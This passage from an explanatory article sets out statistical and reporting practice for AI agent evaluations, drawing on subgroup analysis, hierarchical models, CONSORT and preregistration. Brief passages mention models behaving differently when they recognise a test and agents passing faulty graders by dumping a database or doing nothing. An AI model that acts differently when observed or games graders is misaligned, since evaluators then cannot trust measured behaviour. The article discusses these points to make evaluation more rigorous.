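The fourth answer requires some judgement. ICEMAN counts the characteristics by which researchers divided the patients, and the group used only one, the domain. But under the manual, users should also consider other sources of multiple comparisons, and the group had four variants and five domains.

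When every answer reduces credibility, ICEMAN rates the claim's credibility as very low, meaning a probability below 25% that the effect is real. It then advises using the overall estimate for every subgroup, so the group would expect C to gain two points in web forms, as on the whole benchmark. If the group had written beforehand that C should help with web forms, and had tested only that, the first and fourth answers would support the claim, but the other two weaknesses would still limit it to moderate credibility.

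A much stronger medical claim also received only a moderate rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, injured patients treated within an hour had 0.68 times the usual risk of bleeding to death. The ratio was 0.79 for treatment between one and three hours, and 1.44 after that. The researchers had specified these three periods in advance, and the interaction p-value was below 0.0001.

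The probabilities attached to the ratings are rough. Schandelmaier and colleagues call their numerical thresholds arbitrary and doubt there will ever be enough attempts to confirm claims to check the ratings. The questionnaire is more useful for finding a claim's weak points than for calculating the chance that it is true.

ICEMAN also has no question about training seeds, which have no equivalent in an ordinary drug trial. Nine of C's twelve web-form successes came from its first checkpoint. Outside web forms, that checkpoint solved 8 of 160 tasks, the same as the average of the other two, so its lead is only in web forms. If only one in three of C's training runs produces this skill, the training is less useful than the risk ratio of 6 suggests. If the other two checkpoints solved two web forms and one web form respectively, a t-interval based on the three seeds runs from far below zero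 to a gain of about 36 points.

### Pulling each domain towards the average

Using the overall estimate everywhere assumes that C helps equally in all domains, while using each domain's own result assumes that the other domains are irrelevant. Partial pooling is a compromise. It applies the shrinkage that reduced C's overall rate from 6% to 5.1% to the separate domains:

pooled gain = overall gain + w × (domain gain − overall gain), where w = D² / (D² + s²).

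Here s is the standard error of the domain's gain, and D is the standard deviation of the true gains across domains. The larger D is, the more each domain's estimate depends on its own result.

With 120 attempts per method and success rates around 5%, s is about 2.8 points. The variance of C's five gains is 12.7 (in squared percentage points), of which noise would account for 7.9. The square root of the remaining 4.8 gives an estimate for D of about 2.2 points. The table shows the pooled gains, in percentage points, for this value of D and two others.

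| Domain | Observed gain | D = 1 | D = 2.2 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 8.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| E-mail | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Calendars | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| File management | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The estimate for web forms falls by almost half, to 4.4 points. It is still the largest and is probably a better forecast than 8.3 or 2.0. But five domains are very few for estimating D, and the data are compatible with any value of D from zero to about 10 points.

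Pooling can also hide a real gain in a single domain. Suppose C's training adds 8.3 points in web forms and nothing elsewhere. The pooled estimates would understate the gain in web forms and show a gain of more than a point in each of the other domains. More data would mostly correct this. With ten times as many attempts and the same observed gains, the pooled estimate would be 7.9 points for web forms and 0.1 for spreadsheets. If the researchers know beforehand why one domain should differ, for example because C practised only on web forms, they can also include that in the model so that the estimate for web forms is not pulled towards those for the other domains.

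### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers usually do this with a multilevel model, also called a hierarchical model. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used such a model to compare two classifiers on many data sets, and found smaller estimation errors than when they averaged each data set's results separately.

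HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, applies the method to language models and agents. In its simplest example, the log odds of success in each domain come from a normal distribution around an overall average. The standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) with a scale of 0.1 in log odds. At a success rate of 5%, a difference of 0.1 is only about half a percentage point. The prior did little harm in that example because each domain had more than 1,000 questions, enough data to outweigh it. On a hard benchmark with 120 attempts per domain, the same prior would pull almost every difference between domains close to zero. Anyone who uses such a model when successes are rare should try several priors and report how much the domain estimates change.

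Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with little data. C and the baseline each solved 5 of 120 spreadsheet tasks, so their intervals are identical and they would count as equivalent, but their true rates could still differ threefold.

To show whether C is especially good at web forms, the statistical model also needs a separate term for each combination of method and domain. A term for the difficulty of web forms is not enough, because it raises or lowers all the methods' scores together. In the comparison of six language models, Mandujano Reyes at first included only a term for how hard each of the 14 subjects was. For the same reason, this term contributed little to comparisons between the models.

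*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared four methods and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable results on an agent benchmark. Their estimates of the benefit of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of tasks. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior can make any estimate stable.

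### Averaging over tasks or over domains

When domains differ in size, the overall score can depend on whether it is averaged over tasks or over domains. Averaging over tasks gives larger domains more weight. If the average is over domains, all domains have equal weight, so each task in a small domain has more influence than a task in a large one. In the invented study, the two averages agree because all five domains have 40 tasks.

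Averaging over questions can give a very different score from averaging over domains. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over questions is about 78%, and the average over the two domains is about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the second, since an overall score shouldn't depend on reasoning benchmarks happening to have more questions.

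Whether to average over tasks or over domains depends on what the score is for. If the benchmark's mix of tasks matches somebody's work, the average over tasks estimates how often the agent will succeed in that work. If the domains represent separate abilities of equal interest, the average over domains makes more sense. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also point out that combining results at different levels reveals different properties of an agent. Since the choice can change the size of a gain, researchers should make it before they see the results. Reporting both averages adds only one number.

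An average over domains can be noisier than an average over all tasks, because a domain with few tasks counts as much as one with many. For a fixed set of K domains with independent results, the standard error of the domain average is √(SE₁² + … + SE_K²)/K.

### A study with nine domains and three seeds

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) publish the number of successes for every seed and domain, which makes a domain result unusually easy to check. They trained customer-service agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The baseline was rewarded only for the final outcome of a conversation. The new method, FACA, also gave credit for each part of the conversation based on a simulated user's reaction, counting confirmation in the agent's favour and objections against it.

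Zhao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and evaluated every checkpoint once, on 818 tasks in nine domains. The domains come from three versions of the same benchmark and cover airlines, shops, telecoms and a bank. FACA raised the average over domains by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 points for the larger one, and the average over tasks by 6.2 and 12.2 points.

Nearly all of the larger model's gain comes from the two telecom domains, which contribute 9.9 of the 10.2 points. The totals over three seeds are:

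| Model and domains | Baseline | FACA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, telecom | 207 of 684 (30.3%) | 324 of 684 (47.4%) | 17.1 points |
| 8B, other seven | 669 of 1,770 (37.8%) | 703 of 1,770 (39.7%) | 1.9 points |
| 14B, telecom | 263 of 684 (38.5%) | 569 of 684 (83.2%) | 44.7 points |
| 14B, other seven | 834 of 1,770 (47.1%) | 828 of 1,770 (46.8%) | −0.3 points |

Zhao and colleagues state in their abstract that the gains are concentrated in telecoms, and the difference is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. Pairing the larger model's runs by seed and treating each pair as one observation gives a gain in telecoms 45 points larger than the gain elsewhere, with an interval from 32 to 58. The pattern also appears in both model sizes and both versions of the telecom benchmark.

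For the smaller model, each of the three baseline checkpoints solved exactly 69 of 228 telecom tasks, and each of the three FACA checkpoints solved exactly 108. Training runs with different seeds rarely agree this closely, so the scatter between these seeds is a poor guide to how much a fourth seed would differ.

The shop results show why agreement between seeds is not enough. With the smaller model, FACA lost 8.4 points on the oldest version of the shop domain and gained 7.9 on the next. With the larger model, it lost 6.7 points on that second version. In each case, the FACA checkpoints scored either all above or all below every baseline checkpoint. A reader who saw only one of these results might conclude that FACA reliably helps, or reliably harms, agents that serve shoppers, but the three results together support neither conclusion.

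Results on smaller groups of tasks are even less reliable. On 29 telecom tasks about loss of phone service, the larger model's first FACA checkpoint solved 20 and the baseline solved 24. FACA solved four tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved eight that FACA failed, which gives a p-value of 0.39. This doesn't show that FACA is weak on these tasks, just as the web-form result doesn't show that C is strong on web forms.

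Zhao and colleagues attribute the telecom result to how much users' reactions reveal about whether the agent's last step worked, since users in these tasks change settings on their own phones and report what happened. An experiment with the smaller model supports this explanation. When the researchers randomised whether each reaction counted for or against the agent, the telecom score was 26%, compared with 47% for normal FACA and 30% for the baseline. Shifting the reactions by one turn gave 29%. Each condition had only one training run, but the differences are large. The explanation would be more convincing if the researchers used it to predict, before testing, which new domains FACA will help with.

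### When a domain result can lead

A gain in one domain can be the headline result when the researchers named the domain and the direction in advance, have a tested explanation for the gain, and find it again with new seeds. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical studies, also recommends stating the expected direction in the protocol and reporting a formal interaction test. The telecom result meets the last two of the three conditions fairly well, but nothing suggests that the researchers named the domain and direction in advance. The result should still appear beside the overall average, because a reader who sees only "10.2 points better" will expect a benefit in domains where the larger model showed none.

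C's gain in web forms meets none of the conditions yet. The group could first read the nine successful attempts from the first checkpoint to see whether they share a skill, such as handling a date picker, or exploit a fault in the grader. It could then write down a prediction for web forms, train C and the baseline with new seeds, and test them on new forms. If the true rates were 10% and 1.7%, about 120 independent attempts with each method would give 80% power to detect the difference. But a gain chosen for its size is probably an overestimate. If the true gain were the pooled estimate of 4.4 points, each method would need about 300 attempts, before allowing for differences between checkpoints.

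## What do reporting standards for clinical trials require, and what carries over to agents?

To judge the web-form result, a reader needs to know whether the group predicted it, how many comparisons they made, and whether they left out any training runs. A reader cannot learn any of this from the counts of solved tasks. Readers of clinical trials have the same problem, so many medical journals ask researchers to follow CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials.

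### How CONSORT arose

CONSORT is a standard for reporting randomised trials, in which chance decides which treatment each patient receives. It grew out of two separate proposals made in 1994, was first published in 1996, and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the developers surveyed 317 people about possible changes and discussed the answers with 30 experts. They added seven items, revised three and deleted one. The statement contains a 30-item checklist and a diagram of what happened to the participants.

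Researchers use the checklist when they write up a trial, and editors and reviewers use it to find what is missing. Hopewell and colleagues stress that it does not measure quality, because it covers what to report and leaves the choice of methods to the researchers. A trial with three patients in each group could satisfy every item, and so could a study of variant C. Satisfying the checklist would not strengthen the evidence for C, but it would let readers see how weak that evidence was.

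### Reporting the main result

Under Item 26, researchers should report, for each outcome, the number of participants analysed in each group, the result in each group, and the size of the effect with a confidence interval. If the outcome is binary, such as death or success on a task, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect.

Hopewell and colleagues give an example of good reporting from a trial that compared early with delayed treatment of newborn babies. The outcome was death or a continuing need for oxygen at the expected date of delivery. It occurred in 429 of 1,344 babies in the early group (31.9%) and 514 of 1,346 in the delayed group (38.2%). The risk ratio was 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), and the difference was −6.3 percentage points (interval −9.9 to −2.7).

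In the same format, variant C succeeded in 36 of 600 attempts (6.0%) and the baseline in 24 of 600 (4.0%). The risk ratio is 1.5 (0.91 to 2.48) and the difference is 2.0 points (−0.5 to 4.5). This is far more informative than "50% better", but the intervals treat all 600 attempts as independent. Treating each seed as one observation widens the interval for the difference to −3.6 to 7.6 points. An agent study can therefore comply fully with item 26 and still overstate the precision of its result.

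Hopewell and colleagues also warn against giving a separate interval for each group and none for the difference between them. A bar chart with an error bar on each agent's score has this fault. Readers have to guess from the overlap whether the agents differ, and the error bars don't reflect that both agents attempted the same tasks.

Few trials follow item 26 in full. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 200 trial reports from January 2019, of which 198 included a statistical analysis. Of those 198, only 8% gave both an absolute and a relative effect with confidence intervals, and 38% gave a p-value without any measure of the effect. Only 3% of the abstracts gave both effects with intervals.

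Rombach and colleagues suggest that journals should either enforce the recommendation or relax it. All the researchers in their sample who reported both effects used a different statistical method for each. Extra analyses produce more false positives and let researchers choose the more flattering result. Rombach and colleagues therefore argue that reporting the rate in each group and one measure of effect may be enough.

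This seems right for a simple comparison, since anyone who sees 6% and 4% can work out both the absolute and the relative gain. The worry about extra analyses is less convincing, because both effects come from the same counts and researchers can decide beforehand which one to test. But an interval is much harder to work out than an effect, so if a paper gives only one interval, it should be for the measure in the headline.

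### Counting every run

The CONSORT flow diagram shows how many participants researchers assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and how many the analysis included. Participants often don't drop out at random. If a drug makes some patients so ill that they leave the trial, an analysis of only the remaining patients will make the drug look better than it is. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they completed the treatment.

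A report can omit training runs in the same way. Suppose the group had needed five runs to get C's three checkpoints because two runs collapsed and produced agents that solved nothing. C's 36 successes would then come from 1,000 attempts instead of 600, a success rate of 3.6%, which is below the baseline's 4%. Anyone who adopts C will face the same risk of collapse, so the failed runs belong in the average. If a power cut had ended the two runs instead, the group could fairly leave them out. Under CONSORT, the group should report the reasons for such exclusions, and Hopewell and colleagues do not accept "protocol deviation" as a sufficient explanation.

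Single attempts need the same care, because ignoring crashes would raise the score of an agent that crashes mostly on difficult tasks. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on searching scientific papers for facts about fruit fly genes, avoids this by giving a score of zero to any run that fails or returns nothing.

### Planned and unplanned comparisons

Several CONSORT items help readers tell whether a finding was predicted or discovered afterwards. Researchers should report the trial's registration number and date (item 2), where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan (item 3), and any important changes made after the trial began, with reasons (item 10). They should also separate the additional analyses they planned from those they thought of later (items 21d and 28).

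Researchers should state which subgroups they examined, why, and how many they specified in advance. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 72 surgical trials, 27 of which reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. Of these analyses, 91% were post hoc and only 6% used an interaction test. The group's claim about web forms would fit this pattern.

Item 21a only asks researchers to disclose any correction for multiple comparisons, or the lack of one. *Reporting of Multi-Arm Parallel-Group Randomized Trials* (2019), by Edmund Juszczak and three co-authors, extends the 2010 checklist to trials with three or more groups by expanding ten of its items. It asks researchers to identify the trial as having several groups, state hypotheses that refer to all of them, name the main comparisons and report both planned and unplanned ones.

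This extension is especially relevant to agent studies. With a baseline and four variants, the group could have planned four comparisons with the baseline, all ten pairwise comparisons, or just one comparison. C's lead over D has a p-value of 0.04 before correction. Readers can judge that number only if they know which comparisons the group planned, if any.

### Harms and limitations

Under item 27, trial reports should include all harms in each group. Hopewell and colleagues strongly discourage reporting only harms above some threshold, and want researchers to include any harm they looked for systematically and did not find. Their reason is that journal articles often omit harms. For example, a reanalysis of six trials of the drug gabapentin found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

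For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a regression, a task that the baseline solves and the variant fails. C solved twelve more tasks than the baseline over three seeds, but the totals would be the same whether C gained twelve and lost none or gained thirty and lost eighteen. The difference matters to a user who relies on the lost tasks. Losses therefore belong in the main results. For Zhao and colleagues' customer-service agents, the method that greatly improved telecom scores also reduced some scores for shops.

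The success rate also doesn't measure every harm. An agent may complete more tasks by taking more steps, spending more money or ignoring instructions about what it may change. A study that measured only success can't rule out these harms, and its report should make that clear.

That would be one of the limitations in item 30, which also covers bias, imprecision and whether the results apply elsewhere. Hopewell and colleagues specifically warn against treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equally good.

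### Whether reporting standards work

A Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and co-authors (2012) combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that endorsed the standard with journals that did not, using 27 measures of how completely papers reported a trial. Endorsing journals did better on 25, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest difference was that papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to adequately describe how the researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments secret.

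This is modest evidence that endorsement helps. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had stricter editors, and endorsement is often little more than a sentence in the instructions to authors. A widely endorsed recommendation can still have little effect, as the 8% in the review by Rombach and colleagues shows.

Experiments suggest that reporting checklists work better when someone other than the authors applies them. In the WebCONSORT trial (2016), authors received a checklist tailored to their type of trial while revising their papers, but reporting did not clearly improve. In a small randomised trial at the journal *BMJ Open*, David Blanco and co-authors (2020) had a researcher check manuscripts against CONSORT during peer review and tell the authors what was missing, and those papers became more complete. An AI conference that wants better reports should therefore have someone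 other than the authors check papers against the checklist.

### CONSORT translated for agent studies

Most of the items above have a counterpart in an agent study.

| Clinical trial (CONSORT item) | Agent study | What readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (12, 25) | Tasks and training seeds | The number of each, and how the researchers chose the tasks |
| Treatment groups (9, 13) | Baseline and variants | Every variant tried, including unsuccessful ones |
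| Treatment as delivered and other care (24) | Training data, computing power and tuning | Whether the baseline received as much effort as the variants |
| Flow diagram (22) | A count of all runs | Runs started, failed, excluded and reported, with reasons |
| Results and effect sizes (26) | Success rates and gains | Counts for each seed, both rates, and an interval for the gain |
| Multiple comparisons (21a) | Variants, domains and benchmarks | The number of comparisons, and any correction |
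| Subgroups (21d, 28) | Domains | Results for all domains, and any predictions |
| Harms (27) | Regressions and costs | Tasks lost, misbehaviour, time and money |
| Interim analyses (16b) | Scores checked during the study | Whether a score influenced the decision to add seeds or tasks |
| Registration and protocol (2, 3) | A dated plan | What the researchers fixed before the final runs |

The row on treatment as delivered is easy to overlook. If a team spends weeks tuning C but takes the baseline's settings from an old paper, part of C's gain may come from the tuning. Clinical trials have a similar problem when additional treatments differ between groups. In one review of 164 cardiovascular trials, 71% reported these treatments inadequately, and those trials found larger effects on average.

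Participants correspond to both tasks and seeds because each checkpoint's 200 attempts depend on one training run. Cluster randomised trials in medicine have the same structure. Researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, and the patients within each one tend to have similar results. A checkpoint is like a hospital with 200 patients. Hall and colleagues, in their protocol for a review of such trials, cite evidence that the median number of clusters may be as low as 12, and note that common statistical models generally need special corrections below about 30 or 40. The invented study has three clusters for each method. Hall and colleagues regard comparing cluster averages as a good choice when there are so few, and the t-interval based on C's three seeds is an analysis of this type.

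### Where an agent study differs from a trial

A patient usually takes part in a trial once, but hundreds of studies may use the same benchmark tasks. Researchers learn which methods do well on those tasks, and copies of the tasks can end up in new models' training data. A method may therefore be well adapted to a benchmark even if its inventors ran their final test only once. A checklist for a single study can't show how much other groups have learned from the same tasks, so new or private tasks are better evidence.

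NAAIMES recommends keeping the tasks for tuning separate from those for the final test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, with a handful for first experiments, but it notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than these percentages. On the invented benchmark, this split would leave 40 to 60 tasks for the final test, and the baseline would solve about two of them. When success is rare, it makes more sense to tune on a small share of the tasks, or on a different benchmark, and keep most of the tasks for the final test.

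Evaluation runs are also easy to repeat. This is mostly an advantage, because every method can attempt every task, whereas a trial cannot give the same patient both treatments for a fatal illness. Other researchers can also rerun the test if they have the checkpoint. But researchers can leave out a disappointing run without anyone else knowing, whereas patients, doctors and an ethics committee know that a trial took place. Reporting the total number of runs is therefore at least as important for agents as the flow diagram is for trials. NAAIMES recommends labelling the log of every run as debugging, development or final testing, which would make the runs easy to count.

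A drug's formula is normally settled before the large trial used to decide whether doctors should prescribe it. Agent researchers often change their method after seeing its scores and test it again on the same benchmark, so a typical paper combines developing the method with testing it. CONSORT has no item for describing this kind of search, because in medicine it happens in laboratory work and smaller trials before the one being reported. An agent paper needs to describe the search or confirm its result in a separate test that could not influence the method.

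Blinding matters less for agent benchmarks than for clinical trials. Trials often hide the treatment from patients and doctors because their expectations can change the outcome. Expectations about a training method don't improve a language model's performance, and a script that inspects a database gives the same result whatever the method is called. People and language models that judge answers can still be biased, so researchers should hide from them which method produced each answer. They should also hide the method from anyone who decides whether a failed run was the agent's fault.

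NAAIMES describes a problem closer to the effect of a patient's expectations in a clinical trial. Models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. If training makes a model better at recognising tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. The test itself has to look like ordinary use, because blinding the researchers would not help.

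### What the AI field already asks for

Conferences have had checklists for several years. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors whether their papers reported error bars or other information about statistical significance. It also asked them to state which source of variation the error bars captured and whether the bars showed a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors had to disclose whether the whole project had used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. This disclosure is a small step towards a flow diagram, although it reveals only that other runs took place, not their results. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason.

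*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar advice to reviewers. Reviewers should expect authors to justify their choice of benchmark, baseline and measure, and should not accept a benchmark's popularity as a justification. They should normally treat missing details as a reason to request a revision.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. The checklist covers whether the tasks require the ability being tested, whether the grader recognises success, and how the developers report results. Its thirteen reporting items include measures of statistical significance, comparisons with suitable baselines, and evidence of how much known flaws affect the scores. When Zhu and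 colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, none met every reporting item, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

CONSORT has little guidance on faulty graders, which can easily produce a gain as large as C's two points. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of the tasks by printing the whole database, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the answer. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o, because those requests were impossible and the correct response was to leave the database unchanged. Any study can easily add a do-nothing agent as a baseline.

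In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidance on benchmark tests of language models and agents. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three practices for results, which are to analyse them statistically, share the details and data, and qualify the claims. In the draft, NIST encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks, which would let readers count regressions and run paired tests.

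NIST's draft guidance names two sources of random variation, the model's varying answers and the choice of tasks. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask evaluators to report the variance on each task. Even then, the guidance would not cover differences between training seeds. It is written mainly for people who test a finished model and may be unable to retrain it. Researchers who claim that a training method works need a stricter standard than evaluators do.

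In another NIST document, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain how to analyse benchmarks with multilevel models, which can separate task difficulty from other sources of variation. NIST tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift. Human uplift studies test how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. Their participants are people whom researchers can randomly assign to groups, so much of CONSORT applies directly.

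The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026, represents the views of ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, calculating statistical power, and recording which settings evaluators tried and discarded. Its formal scope excludes agent evaluations, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Arawjo criticises guidance from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute because it calls for confidence intervals but doesn't explain which methods suit small samples. This omission is serious for hard benchmarks, where common methods such as the normal interval or the bootstrap can fail badly.

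### How many AI papers report uncertainty

Arawjo also writes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), where the finding is slightly narrower: 16.0% of the 445 papers reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The researchers searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, for papers that introduced a language-model benchmark. A language model helped with the screening, and 29 experts reviewed the papers that remained.

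The percentage is approximate, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately across all the questions. It also describes papers that present new benchmarks, not papers that train agents and claim a gain. Reporting was even worse for agents that improve themselves, where Zeng and colleagues found no estimate of variance for any of 171 published results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a missing analysis does not mean that the reported differences are noise. Even without a reported interval, a gain of 30 points on 500 tasks is unlikely to be luck in testing, but a gain of two points on 200 tasks could be.

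Trial reports have gaps too, so the 16% doesn't show that medicine is far ahead. Rombach and colleagues found p-values in 83% of their trials, but an estimate of the treatment's effect in only 55%. AI researchers often have the opposite problem of reporting the size of a difference without testing it. Item 26 is useful in both fields because it requires the estimate and its uncertainty together.

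### Preregistration

Since 2005, many leading medical journals have published new trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. For AI evaluations, NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice and describes a process in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiment plans, and draft reports of the results, before they have access to the model.

The group could do this for C without much work. Before training new checkpoints, it would write down the version of C, the number of seeds, the tasks, the main measure and the test, and publish the file with a date. It could still explore the results however it liked, but readers would know that the overall gain was the planned comparison and whether the group had predicted the result on web forms.

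Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease published before and after 2000, when the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials but only 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration may have stopped researchers from switching to whichever outcome looked best. But ordinary care for heart disease also improved over these decades, making it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration probably does not explain the whole change.

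A trial's plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and co-authors (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, against the trials' registrations or protocols. In 58 of them, they found outcomes missing or added without explanation, and the discrepancies were serious enough for a letter to the journal.

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and co-authors object to preregistration itself. They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the theory behind it, and that writing a plan in advance does not improve a poor theory. This is a good point about explanations. If the group preregisters a test of web forms without any idea why C should help there, a positive result will not explain why it did. The objection has less force when the question is whether C solves more tasks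 than the baseline. That question needs little theory, and the main danger is that the group will choose its comparison after seeing the scores.

AI researchers also have practical objections to preregistration. Their methods change from week to week, and a fixed plan could commit them to a version they already know to be inferior. This is a reason not to preregister the search for a method, but it does not apply to the final test. In 2020, a NeurIPS workshop tried a stronger form of preregistration. Reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run, so acceptance did not depend on a positive result. This suits an expensive experiment with a clear question better than a project whose question changes along the way.

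The hardest problem is that a dishonest or impatient group can run the evaluation first and register the plan afterwards. Trial registries have some protection against this because recruiting patients takes months and involves many people, whereas an agent evaluation may take an afternoon. The date on a plan shows when the group wrote it, but not whether the group had already seen the results. The protection is better if the final tasks do not exist when the group registers, or if an independent evaluator holds them and runs the test once. Without such an evaluator, a public plan is still useful because it makes an honest group's later changes visible, including to the group itself.
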